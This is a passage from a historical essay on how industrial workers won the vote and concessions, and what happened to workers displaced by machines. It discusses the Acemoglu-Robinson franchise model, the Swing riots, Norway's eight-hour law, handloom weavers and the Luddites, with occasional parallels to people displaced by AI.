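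French workers learned from repeated revolutions to distrust the state, even when it gave them rights. All men gained the vote in 1848, but in June of that year a republican government sent the army against a workers' rising in Paris. In 1850 parliament took the vote from about three million men with a new residence rule. In 1871 the army killed thousands of people when it suppressed the Paris Commune, the city's revolutionary government. Unions became fully legal only in 1884. In 1906 the main union federation, the General Confederation of Labour, declared itself independent of all political parties and looked to a general strike to end capitalism, a strategy known as syndicalism. In Germany, by contrast, the largest unions worked closely with the Social Democrats.

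Zolberg warns against concluding that French workers were radical and American ones conservative, since these labels describe union leaders better than union members. A larger share of workers belonged to unions in the United States than in France, and most members of the French union federation were not committed to its revolutionary doctrine. A third of the members of the American Federation of Labor disagreed with their leaders' policy of sticking to pay and conditions.

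### The United States: workers by day, neighbours at the polls

In *Citizenship and Justice in the Lives and Thoughts of Nineteenth-Century American Workers*, Montgomery (1991) asks what difference democracy made to American workers who already had it. By 1810 most American states were well on the way to treating the vote as a right of white men, and by the 1840s nearly all had completed the change, while factory workers were still few. Even in 1850, manufacturing, construction, mining, transport and domestic service together employed only 21 per cent of the labour force, slightly less than the share who were enslaved. Montgomery suggests that the reform met little resistance because wage earners were too few to threaten small property owners.

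Rhode Island was the exception. It had many factory towns, but only men who owned $134 worth of land and had been accepted as freemen by a town meeting could vote. "Worth makes the man, but sand and gravel make the voter," the reformers complained. In 1842 they set up a rival government and took up arms. As in England, exclusion from the vote gave people a common cause, but the reformers' constitution limited the vote to white men. Many Black Rhode Islanders sided with the conservatives, whose property rule did not mention race.

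Most American states that had no property or tax test still barred paupers, people who lived on public relief, from voting. A worker who lost his wages and went on relief could therefore lose his vote. Paupers owed their labour to the town that supported them, and officials could hire them out or auction them to private citizens. Montgomery concludes that a man's wage contract had become, like property, a sign of membership in the political community.

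In *City Trenches*, the best-known explanation of American class politics, Katznelson argues that workers came to see workplace politics and community politics as separate. At work they thought of themselves as labour, joined unions and went on strike, sometimes with great violence. At home they thought of themselves as Irish or German, Catholic or Protestant, and as residents of a particular ward.

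The party machines, the local organisations that ran many American cities, reinforced this division. They had been competing for workers' votes since before there were many factories. A ward boss could find a man a city job or help him become a citizen, and in return the man voted for the boss's party. The boss did not need to take sides between workers and employers. In his chapter of the collection, Martin Shefter describes how workers came to deal with their employers through one set of organisations and with the state through another. In Katznelson's account, demands that do not fit the rules of either sphere fail because of this division.

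In 1886, New York's unions ran the economist Henry George for mayor. He won 68,000 votes, losing to the Democrat, who had about 90,000, but beating the Republican, Theodore Roosevelt. Within a year George's supporters had split, and most workers had gone back to their old parties. The campaign shows that American workers could vote as a class when someone organised them, but the existing parties made it hard to keep them together.

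### Immigration, race and repression

Immigration is a rival explanation. Around 1909 a federal commission found that more than half of the workers in the main mining and manufacturing industries had been born abroad. They spoke many languages, and employers could set them against each other. *From Class to Culture* (Hechter 2004) argues that a class containing several status groups, such as ethnic or religious ones, is less likely to become class-conscious. But immigrants also brought class politics with them. Five of the eight anarchists convicted in Chicago after the Haymarket bombing of 1886 came from Germany, and the city's German neighbourhoods had socialist newspapers and clubs much like those in Berlin. Ethnic ties helped workers there organise, though they did so mostly in German.

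Race was a deeper division. Many unions excluded Black workers, and from the 1890s southern states took the vote from most Black men. Even in unions that admitted Black members, solidarity at work did not extend to the neighbourhoods where members lived. *Segmented Work, Race-Conscious Workers* cites a survey of white members of industrial unions in Detroit, taken after the Second World War, in which only 18 per cent supported racially integrated neighbourhoods. Most members of the car workers' union also backed conservative candidates for city office who promised to keep neighbourhoods segregated. This is close to what Katznelson would predict, since the same people acted as workers at the plant and as white residents at the polls. But the separation of work and home does not explain why race mattered so much at home, so his theory also needs the history of slavery and segregation.

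Repression was as harsh in America as in much of Europe, but American judges and troops mostly targeted strikes and left workers free to vote for the usual parties. Bismarck's law had singled out a party, so voting for it was itself a way to resist. In 1894 a federal court ordered the leaders of a national railway strike to stop, President Grover Cleveland sent troops to Chicago, and Debs went to jail for six months. Courts also undid what workers won through elections. New York's cigar makers persuaded the state legislature to ban cigar-making in tenement homes, and in 1885 the state's highest court struck the ban down. The political scientist Victoria Hattam argues that unions came to rely on bargaining with employers because of defeats like this.

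### Is any of these countries the normal case?

To ask "why is there no socialism in the United States?" is to assume that there should have been. Somers credits Katznelson and Zolberg with treating each country as a variation that needs its own political explanation, rather than as a deviation from Marx's prediction, as earlier scholars had. But she thinks their book stops short of its own most radical implications. She has some grounds for this, because Calhoun reports that in his introduction Katznelson asks historians to exhaust the effects of capitalism before they turn to anything else. That approach still implies that wage labour normally leads to class, and that religion and the state explain the exceptions.

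Somers had made a similar complaint about English history in *Narrativity, Narrative Identity, and Social Action*, first published in 1992. She argued that historians kept casting early English workers as revolutionaries or reformists to prove or disprove Marx. She proposed asking instead what stories people told about who they were and which rights they had, with class as one possible answer.

The urban theorist Kian Tajbakhsh reached a related criticism through his work with New York housing groups in the 1980s, where he met people who acted as tenants in one setting and as workers in another. In *The Promise of the City*, he praises Katznelson for taking this split seriously but says Katznelson still treats class as the real identity that the split has broken up. Tajbakhsh argues that racial differences are not fragments of an earlier class unity, because no such unity ever existed.

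The comparison is still worth making despite these objections. Germany had a mass workers' party and America did not, and the German outcome needs as much explanation as the American one. The same caution applies to people displaced by AI. Anyone who asks why they have failed to form a party assumes that losing a job to a machine would normally lead to one.

### What the state and older loyalties contributed

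Economic position still mattered. Between 1917 and 1920, strikes swept through countries with very different political histories, from Glasgow to Turin and Budapest. Cronin, in *Labor Insurgency and Class Formation*, finds their similarity and timing striking. He attributes the strikes to wartime hardship, as well as to changes in production and the growth of settled working-class districts in the big cities, which had made collective action easier everywhere. The results differed more than the strikes did: Britain's long parliamentary tradition kept unrest there from threatening the state's legitimacy, while in much of central Europe the old regimes fell. Economic change seems to explain fairly well when workers could act together, but politics and older loyalties did much to decide the identity they shared when they did.

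Class politics depended on whether workers' votes could change the government, as well as on when they got the vote. German men, like white American men, could vote before most of them worked in industry. They still built a class party, because their votes could not change the government and the state treated their party as an enemy. People displaced by AI in a democracy would be closer to the Americans, because their votes could change the government, but they would not share a workplace. American workers acted as a class at work, even though they were divided at the polls. People without jobs would have only their homes and neighbourhoods to organise in, which is where American workers were least likely to act as a class.

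## What gave industrial workers the power to win concessions?

The Chartists gathered 3.3 million signatures in 1842, but Parliament conceded nothing. By 1920 working men in most of industrial Europe could vote in elections that decided who governed, and many had a legal eight-hour day and some sickness insurance. Workers' arguments had hardly changed since 1842, but those in power now had much more to lose by refusing them.

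Workers could stop production, and they could organise so that an employer in a dispute with one group faced many. They could also threaten revolt, and governments needed them as soldiers and taxpayers. These four sources of power usually occurred together, so it is hard to say what each one achieved. Trying to separate them is still useful because only some of them require people to have jobs.

### Stopping production

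The sociologist Beverly Silver, in *Forces of Labor* (2003), adopts Wright's distinction between structural and associational power and his division of structural power into two types, which she calls marketplace and workplace bargaining power. Marketplace bargaining power comes from being hard to replace. Workers have it when their skills are scarce, when unemployment is low, or when they have another income that lets them wait for a better offer. A basic income would strengthen workers in this last way, but only those an employer wanted back. Workplace bargaining power comes from holding a job where a stoppage halts many other people's work. Railway signalmen have it even if their skills are easy to teach.

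On 30 December 1936, workers in Flint, Michigan, sat down inside two General Motors (GM) plants that made car bodies and refused to leave. High unemployment gave them little bargaining power in the labour market. Their union, the United Auto Workers, was still weak, and GM used a network of spies against it. But GM could not finish cars without bodies, and the strikers also took over the plant that made most of Chevrolet's engines. GM had been producing about 50,000 cars a month in December, but it produced only 125 in the first week of February. By 12 March it had signed a contract with the union, which according to Silver covered twenty plants.

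A fairly small group of activists started the Flint strike, but once they stopped the assembly line, everyone else in the plant had to stop too, whatever they thought of the union. The strikers also had help from Michigan's governor, Frank Murphy, whom union voters had helped to elect the previous November. He sent the National Guard to keep order but would not use it to clear the plants. Under a governor who took the company's side, the strike might have ended like the railway strike of 1894.

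The assembly line let a few hundred workers halt a corporation, but this became clear only when they did it. Many observers had expected the line to destroy unions because it made craft skills unnecessary and let employers hire almost anyone, and it did weaken workers in the labour market. Early predictions about how AI will change workers' power may be no more accurate.

Workers gain associational power by organising in unions. A union decides when to strike, supports the strikers and negotiates a settlement that both sides expect to last. It can sometimes win concessions without a strike. *Labor market Effects of Introducing the 8 hour Workday* (2025) describes how the eight-hour day came to Danish crafts and industry in 1919 through two agreements between the central organisations of workers and employers. The possibility of a strike presumably helped, so the Danish case does not show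 what organisation can achieve alone.

### Why would an elite give away the vote?

Workers won wages and contracts from employers by striking. Only people who already held political power could give them the vote, and those people expected poorer voters to tax them. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites shared the vote anyway to prevent revolution.

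Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites extended the vote, rather than keeping power and paying people off, because the poor could not trust the payments to last. In their account, poor people can revolt only now and then. *A Theory of Political Transitions* adds that they have least to lose from revolt in times such as recessions. An elite can offer transfers at such a moment, but it has no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed, and the poor know this. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which gave the two economists a share of that year's economics prize, calls this a commitment problem. Extending the vote solves it by changing who sets taxes, so the transfers continue when revolt is no longer a threat.

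The model divides everyone into rich and poor, with the poor in the majority. A revolt always succeeds and leaves the rich with nothing, but it destroys part of the economy. If the elite concedes nothing, revolt pays for the poor when

*μY / λ > y*

Here *μ* is the share of the economy that survives the revolt, *Y* is average income across the population, *λ* is the proportion of people who are poor, and *y* is what a poor person earns now. The left side is what each poor person would get if the poor divided up what survived. Greater inequality makes revolt more tempting because it raises *Y* compared with *y*. In quiet times *μ* is zero, so the poor would gain nothing by revolting.

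In an invented example, a country has 80 workers who earn £10 a year each and 20 owners who earn £60 each. Total income is £2,000, or £20 a head. A revolt would destroy half the economy and leave the workers £1,000 to share, or £12.50 each. The state can tax at most half of all income, because at higher rates people would move into activities it cannot tax. If it taxes everyone at that rate and shares the money equally, each person keeps half their income and receives £10.

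| Invented example: average yearly income | Each worker | Each owner |
|---|---|---|
| No concessions | £10 | £60 |
| Revolt | £12.50 | £0 |
| Transfers in one year out of ten | £10.50 | £58 |
| Transfers in eight years out of ten | £14 | £44 |
| Votes for everyone | £15 | £40 |

Suppose the workers can threaten revolt in one year out of ten. The owners would like to pay transfers in that year only and keep an average of £58. But the workers would then average £10.50, which is less than revolt would bring them, so they would refuse. With the vote they would get £15 every year and have no reason to revolt. The owners accept £40 because the alternative is nothing. (The full model gives later years somewhat less weight than earlier ones, but this would not change the choice here unless people cared very little about the future.)

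If workers can threaten revolt in eight years out of ten, the owners will have to pay most of the time, and temporary transfers are enough to keep the peace. So a workers' movement that can always threaten revolt may be less likely to win the vote than one that can do so only occasionally. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had Europe's strongest socialist party, got social insurance under Bismarck while its political system stayed largely the same. The explanation is ingenious, but it rests on one country, and German men already had a vote, although a weak one.

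Some of the model's assumptions are hard to accept. The elite can pay the poor or share power with them, but it cannot send in troops, as governments did at Peterloo and against the Paris Commune. The model also treats the poor as a single player. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this by saying that rebels could deny the gains to anyone who stayed at home, but they set aside the problem that each person may wait for others to move first. They also assume that nobody can take the vote back, although the French parliament took it from about three million men in 1850. However, the model does not require the poor to have jobs, which matters for people displaced by AI.

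Britain's Reform Act of 1832 fits Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model badly. In the model, extending the vote creates a commitment to transfers only if the new voters make the poor a majority of the electorate, but the Act left out nearly all workers. Acemoglu and Robinson say they could add a middle class to the model to allow for reform in stages.

### Did fear of revolt change the election of 1831?

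Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, told Parliament he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow", but he may have said this only to reassure nervous colleagues. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, looked instead at how people voted after seeing violence nearby.

The violence came from the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, in which English farm labourers burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines. The riots peaked between two general elections. The second, in the spring of 1831, was close to a referendum on reform, because the Commons had just approved Grey's bill by 302 votes to 301 and he needed a larger majority. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within ten kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared the counts with the share of each constituency's seats won by the Whigs and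 Radicals, who supported the bill, while allowing for earlier support for them there.

Each extra riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share of a constituency's seats. The reformers' share was about 5 points higher in the quarter of constituencies with the most riots (at least twelve) than in the quarter with the fewest (one at most). Across England, their share rose from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent. Aidt and Franck say the riots explain about half of this rise, but their figures seem to imply only about a third. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which at 0.47 points each comes to about 4.5 points.

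Reformers might already have been gaining ground in the places where riots broke out, so Aidt and Franck tested whether the riots were linked to results in the 1830 election, which took place before most of them. They found no significant link. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no significant difference in the 1831 election either. They also used each constituency's travelling time from Sevenoaks in Kent, where the riots began, to isolate the part of the violence that came from its spread along the roads. This method and a related one gave effects two to five times as large, enough to explain the reformers' entire gain. These larger estimates are doubtful. Sevenoaks is close to London, so travelling time may partly measure contact with the capital, although Aidt and Franck try to allow for this. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*,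 argues that the two sets of estimates differ because Aidt and Franck did not account for how the effect varied between places and levels of rioting.

The smaller estimate is fairly good evidence that nearby violence won votes for reform. But the rioters were farm labourers with no organised campaign for the vote, and they did not get it in 1832. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters may have hoped a limited reform would separate radical leaders from the poor. The bill could also have failed at several points besides the election. Aidt and Franck (2019) studied its one-vote victory in the Commons in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* and found that peaceful agitation and mass support had played an important role. Some MPs also had selfish reasons to support the bill, especially those from counties that stood to gain seats.

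### Do industrial workers make better revolutionaries?

*Who Revolts?* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) examines movements that opposed governments around the world from 1900 to 2006 and records which social group dominated each one. Democracy followed most reliably when industrial workers dominated the movement. The evidence for movements led by the urban middle classes was mixed. Farm labourers could frighten English voters in 1831, but movements dominated by peasants after 1900 rarely led to democratic reform, either because they lacked the power to change the regime or because they did not want democracy.

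The link was stronger in urban societies and in recent decades. It held after the researchers controlled for other plausible explanations, but statistical controls cannot establish cause as reliably as an experiment could. Workers may also be more willing to join a movement when the regime is already failing. *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* credits workers' success to unions, international labour networks and social democratic parties. These are sources of associational power, but industrial workers could also strike, and comparing who led each movement cannot show which mattered more.

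The same article contrasts Tunisia, where organised labour was part of the coalition that led the country to democracy after 2011, with Egypt, where urban professionals led a narrower movement and democracy failed. Strong unions helped Tunisians win democracy but could not guarantee that it would last. Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021 and has since ruled largely unchecked.

### The eight-hour day after the Russian Revolution

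Norway is a useful test of whether fear can win concessions where people already have the vote. All Norwegian men had the vote by 1898 and all women by 1913, except people on poor relief. Parliament still rejected the eight-hour day in 1909 and 1915, then passed an eight-hour law unanimously in 1919.

Rasmussen and Knutsen, in *Reforming to Survive*, argue that the Russian Revolution of 1917 gave workers the power to win concessions. In Norway, radicals took over the Labour Party, which in 1919 joined the Comintern, Moscow's new international organisation of communist parties. Workers and soldiers formed councils on the Russian model. In archives and parliamentary records, Rasmussen and Knutsen found police, officers, employers and politicians who sincerely thought that revolution might be near. *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies* quotes the head of the main employers' federation admitting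 that it had once fought workers' demands with every means it had and must now give up some of its old principles. In 1920 the Conservative prime minister specified who should take over if a coup removed the government.

Politicians also changed the electoral system, which had given Labour 18 seats when a proportional share would have been about 41. Norwegian workers could already vote, but their votes won too few seats until other parties began to fear what workers might do instead of voting.

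Concessions that took effect before the fear faded, in about 1923, generally lasted, but promises did not. Parliament approved an old-age pension in principle in 1923 but never voted to put it into practice, and it was 1936 before a Labour government passed a less generous version. Acemoglu and Robinson predict this kind of lapse, but the eight-hour day survived even though nobody had gained the vote along with it. A law already in force can apparently outlast the threat that produced it, perhaps because people would notice and resist its repeal.

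To see whether Norway was unusual, Rasmussen and Knutsen compared countries around the world. They could not measure fear directly, so they used Leon Trotsky's January 1919 list of radical groups invited to the first Comintern meeting. *Reforming to Survive* reports that, among 87 countries, the normal legal working week for factory workers in 1919 was about 11 hours shorter in those with an invited group than in the rest. The gap had been about three hours in 1916 and six in 1917. When they reran the analysis as if the invitations had gone out in various earlier years, they found no significant effect. A gap of three to five hours remained in 1989, which they attribute partly to the communist parties founded after 1919.

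The 11 hours are a difference in legal limits and may not match the difference in hours people worked. Rasmussen and Knutsen counted countries with no legal limit as having a 72-hour week, so a first law could appear as an enormous cut. Measuring only whether a country passed a law in 1919 that shortened the working week avoids this problem, and countries with an invited group were about 40 percentage points more likely to pass one. A harder problem is that Trotsky invited radicals from places where workers may already have been strong, so his list could reflect their strength as well as their rulers' fear. Rasmussen and Knutsen's results hold when they allow for the strength of social democratic parties, economic growth and experience of war. They claim to have found only a partial explanation, which seems fair because so much else changed that year.

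### Soldiers, munitions and taxes

In July 1915 about 200,000 miners in south Wales went on strike, although the government had made wartime strikes in essential industries illegal. A peacetime strike would have hurt the coal owners, but this one also threatened the war effort because the navy needed Welsh coal. Ministers could not put 200,000 people in prison, and they granted most of the miners' demands within a week.

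Silver argues that workers gained this kind of power over their governments from the late nineteenth century, as rivalry between empires grew and armies came to depend on mass conscription and heavy industry. Governments expanded workers' rights to keep them loyal, and they also needed workers' money. In 1915 Britain lowered the income at which people started paying income tax from £160 to £130 a year, so many better-paid manual workers had to pay it for the first time. Before the First World War, about four in ten British men could not vote. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men aged 19 or over who had served in the war.

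But a government can conscript soldiers without giving them rights. Prussia had conscripted men since 1814, yet it kept the unequal voting system it introduced in 1849 until defeat and revolution ended it in 1918. Norway, Sweden and Denmark stayed neutral in the First World War, yet workers in all three won major concessions within a year or so of its end. Fear of revolution spread to neutral countries more easily than the need for soldiers did. Workers' dependence on the state also weakened their solidarity across borders. In 1914 most European socialist parties dropped their promises of international solidarity and supported their own governments.

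### Would workers have won these things anyway?

Party competition is the most obvious alternative explanation for why workers got the vote. In 1867 the Conservative Benjamin Disraeli, whose party lacked a majority in the Commons, carried a reform more radical than the Liberal bill he had helped to defeat a year earlier. It made working men the majority of voters in every urban constituency. Disraeli may have hoped they would vote Conservative in gratitude at the next election.

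Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that Disraeli extended the vote in the 1867 Reform Act to win elections. The Conservatives were strongest in the countryside, but the act increased the number of voters by 145 per cent in the towns and only 45 per cent in the counties, and the party lost the election of 1868. They concede that Disraeli may still have been trying to win. They think both parties considered reform unavoidable after the slump and the Hyde Park riots of 1866, and fought over its terms. That is plausible, but the terms mattered a great deal to the people who gained the vote. It seems that unrest put reform on the agenda and party rivalry then made it go so far.

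Alternatively, the middle classes may have given workers the vote to gain allies against the rich. British evidence for this is weak, because many middle-class politicians feared what one opponent of reform in the 1860s described as "enabling the poor to tax the rich". Swedish evidence is stronger. The Liberals and Social Democrats formed a coalition in 1917 and put equal voting for men before parliament, but the Conservatives blocked it until November 1918, when they gave way after revolution in Germany and mass protests at home. The coalition could not have passed the reform without the threat of revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values explain votes for women better than fear of revolution does.

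Economic growth is a stronger rival explanation for improved living standards. Acemoglu and Robinson note that inequality in England and Wales fell sharply after the reforms of 1867 and 1884, from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has it all. They admit the data are not very reliable. They name the growing proportion of skilled workers, along with redistribution, as a main cause of the fall, and cite the economic historian Jeffrey Williamson's argument that new technology raised wages compared with income from capital.

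The timing supports growth as the explanation, because Britain introduced old-age pensions in 1908 and health and unemployment insurance in 1911, after the fall that these figures record. Schooling became free in 1891, but most of the children who benefited were only starting work by 1901. At first, the vote probably improved what workers received from the state more than what they earned. Workers in the 1880s and 1890s could live on rising wages while they waited for pensions and insurance, but people without jobs would need the state's help from the start.

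## What happened to the workers whom machines displaced?

The British workers who had won shorter hours, pensions and the vote by 1920 were mostly miners, engineers, railway workers and factory hands, whose occupations had grown with industry. Few of them had lost a trade to a machine, and most of the people who had were long dead. Between about 1770 and 1850, machines took over most hand spinning and handloom weaving and much of the threshing, which had together employed something like a million people. Many of these people petitioned, went on strike or broke machines. They left no lasting organisation of their own, but some of them helped to build the movements that factory workers inherited.

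### Why machines first created jobs for weavers

Before 1770, women spun cotton, wool and flax into yarn at home. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that spinning employed about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the British population, which probably made it the largest occupation outside farming. Machines then quickly reduced the labour that spinning needed. According to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours by hand, 2,000 hours in 1780 on a new machine called the mule, and only 300 hours by about 1795.

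No machine could yet weave yarn profitably, so cheap yarn meant more work for handloom weavers. Many former spinners took up weaving, which was easy to learn and cost little to start. Britain had about 108,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1788 and 184,000 in 1806. Rioters attacked spinning machines in 1779, but cotton workers made no further attempt to stop the machines. Many economists concluded that growing trade would always provide work for the people whom machines replaced.

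Schneider's evidence suggests that many hand spinners were less fortunate. In the early 1830s, 1,563 parishes answered a government survey on the Poor Law. About a third of them said that women had little or irregular work, and 14 per cent said women had none. Schneider also compared some of these parishes with descriptions published around 1770 by the farming writer Arthur Young. Women were spinning in more than 40 per cent of them then, but none reported any spinning in the 1830s.

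The boom in cotton weaving was too small to employ all the displaced hand spinners, and it was concentrated in Lancashire and western Scotland, while women had spun in villages all over Britain. In 1820, cotton weavers and factory hands numbered about 366,000, roughly half the number of hand spinners fifty years earlier, and many of these weavers and factory hands were men. Men and boys held more than half of the factory jobs that replaced hand spinning. *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning* (2024), which draws on an early manufacturer's business records, attributes the shift from women to men mainly to the strength that the hand-powered mule required. Schneider's count of factory jobs comes from the 1851 census. *Child labour and industrialization* (You, 2025) checked that census against factory records and found that it under-reported working children, but the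 missing children could hardly make up for the lost spinning jobs.

Hand spinners were probably the largest group that machines displaced in the industrial revolution, but they had very little influence on its politics. They worked at home, fitted spinning around farm work and housework, and seldom belonged to the kind of trade club from which men built unions. They therefore had few ways to act together on their shared economic position.

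### A quarter of a million weavers

Inventors next turned to weaving. Allen (2018) argues in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* that weavers' high pay encouraged these inventors, because even a fairly inefficient machine was worth using if it replaced expensive labour. According to the local history site Cottontown, handloom weavers earned £2 a week in 1805. That figure probably describes the best-paid weavers or whole families, since the average in the wage series that Acemoglu and Johnson use was about £1.

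In that series, average weekly earnings fell from 240 pence (£1) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, while factory hands continued to earn about 120 pence. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated that the amount of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's earnings could buy fell by nearly two-thirds between around 1800 and the early 1820s. Weavers had reason to exaggerate because they were asking the committee for help, but witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same poverty.

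| Year | Cotton handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 |

Power looms cannot have caused all of this fall in pay. Britain had only about 14,000 of them in 1820, one for every seventeen handloom weavers. Thompson blamed the collapse of the customs and laws that had protected pay and limited entry to the trade. After the war with France ended in 1815, discharged soldiers and Irish migrants took up weaving, and merchants could usually find someone who would accept a lower rate. Power looms caused more of the fall after 1820. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two of them could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home. Handloom weavers' average earnings had fallen to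 75 pence a week by 1830, and Britain had at least 100,000 power looms by 1833.

Some weavers stayed at their handlooms because they hated factory work. At home they chose their own hours and worked alongside their families, while in a factory they had to obey an overseer and keep time by a bell. The historian David Landes called them obstinate for this. But many could not have left even if they had wanted to, because factories were still small in 1820 and mill owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Mill owners also found it useful to keep some handloom weavers. According to Cottontown, manufacturers with power looms still gave handloom weavers work but laid them off first, which is close to what Marx meant by a reserve army of labour.

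Weavers repeatedly asked Parliament for a legal minimum wage, and about 130,000 people signed a petition for one in 1807. The Commons rejected a minimum wage bill the next year, and soldiers killed a man while breaking up the protests that followed in Manchester. In 1812, Scottish weavers persuaded magistrates to set rates under an old law. Employers refused to pay those rates, tens of thousands of weavers went on strike, and the courts jailed their leaders. Parliament repealed the law in 1813. The committee of 1835 favoured a minimum rate, but the Commons would not pass one. In 1841 a royal commission told weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it.

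Thompson claimed that the handloom weavers died out, some of them early because of poverty, and that nobody took their place. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* notes that liberal historians have disputed this. Thompson seems to have been only partly right. Their number fell by five-sixths between 1831 and 1850, which is too fast for death and old age alone, so many of the younger weavers must have found other work.

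English bootmakers fit Thompson's description better. The economic historian Hillary Vipond followed them through the census from 1851 to 1911. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), mechanisation removed 152,000 craft jobs and created 144,000 new ones, but rarely displaced existing bootmakers. The craft shrank because young men stopped entering it. The new jobs were often far from the old ones. *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Vipond, 2020) reported that women had sewn boot uppers by hand all over England, while sewing machinists were concentrated in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire. When a trade declines like this, much of the loss falls on young people who would otherwise have joined it, and they have little reason to think of themselves as displaced workers.

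### Why Ricardo changed his mind

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the time, at first thought that machinery was good for workers. In 1819 he told the Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* in which he said his opinion had changed considerably. He now thought workers were right to believe that machines often harmed them, and he gave an example of how this could happen.

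An employer spends £13,000 a year on wages and makes a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of his workers build a machine while the rest produce goods as before. At the end of the year he owns a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 profit from the goods, which leaves £5,500 for the next year's wages. The employer is as rich as before, but he can now pay fewer than half as many workers.

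Acemoglu and Johnson think events changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. The economist John Barton had sent him a similar argument in 1817, and he had rejected it. Then he sat on a parliamentary committee on the Poor Laws while weavers were protesting about their pay. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and they admit that nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind. The workers in Ricardo's example also lose their jobs, whereas most weavers before 1820 kept theirs and earned less. Even after he changed his mind, Ricardo opposed any restriction on machinery because he thought employers would take their capital abroad.

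### The Luddites

Between 1811 and 1816, workers in the Midlands and the north of England broke machines in the name of Ned Ludd, an imaginary leader whose name they signed on threatening letters. Their aims varied by trade. The stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire had used knitting frames for two centuries and did not object to them. They broke the frames of employers who paid less than the customary rate or made shoddy stockings from wide pieces of cloth. In 1812 they also petitioned for a bill to regulate their trade. The Commons passed a weakened version, but the Lords rejected it.

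The Yorkshire croppers, who raised and sheared the surface of woollen cloth, objected to new machines that could do their whole job. An old law had banned one of these machines, the gig mill, but Parliament repealed the law in 1809 at the manufacturers' request. The croppers were right about the threat. By 1817, of 3,378 croppers counted in Yorkshire, 1,170 had no work and another 1,445 had only part-time work.

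In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds attacked power looms. *The Luddites Were Wrong Then and They’re Wrong Now* (2017), published by FEE, an American free-market foundation, describes rioters at Stockport who wore women's clothes as they smashed looms, and calls the protest futile. It did fail to stop the machines. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the disturbed counties, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The authorities hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813. Thompson wanted to rescue the "Luddite cropper" and the "obsolete" weaver, among others, from "the enormous condescension of posterity" (quoted in Palmer, *Homage to Edward Thompson, Part II*, 1994). The croppers and knitters deserve this at least in part, because they had asked Parliament to enforce existing laws or pass new ones, and Parliament had refused.

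### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The farm labourers who rioted between 1830 and 1832 had lost winter work to threshing machines. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much grain as by hand. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the riots. They searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, and added machines described in farming surveys. Across 9,674 parishes in England and Wales, riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of those with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent of those without one.

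This difference alone does not show that machines caused riots, because parishes with machines might have had more unrest for other reasons, or farmers who feared riots might have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with clay were less likely to have a machine. Clay should not otherwise have reduced unrest. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines and about half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830, soil had made no significant difference to unrest, which supports the idea that it affected the riots through the machines.

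The soil method gives an estimate of about 6.5 more riots for each extra machine, compared with roughly 0.4 from the simpler method. The larger estimate can't be literally true, because the average parish had 0.062 recorded machines and 0.31 riots, and 6.5 riots per machine would mean more riots than took place. The likely reason is that the newspapers mentioned only a small proportion of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had an advertisement for one. Each recorded machine therefore represents several unadvertised ones. The evidence that machines caused riots is good, but the number of riots per machine is unreliable.

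Labourers with other ways to earn a living were less likely to riot over machines. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the rest. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. Caprettini and Voth treat these results as suggestive, because the soil method was too weak to use on the smaller groups of parishes. The results are plausible, though, since a labourer who could walk to a mill town and find work had less reason to riot. Those who went became part of the industrial working class.

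The courts sentenced 252 people to death. The authorities hanged nineteen and transported nearly 500 people to Australia. The rioters still had more success against machines than the Luddites had. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that many farmers were slow to bring threshing machines back, and judged the labourers the most effective machine-breakers of the century. The labourers did not build an organisation on this success, and had no national union until 1872.

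### Did other workers gain what the weavers lost?

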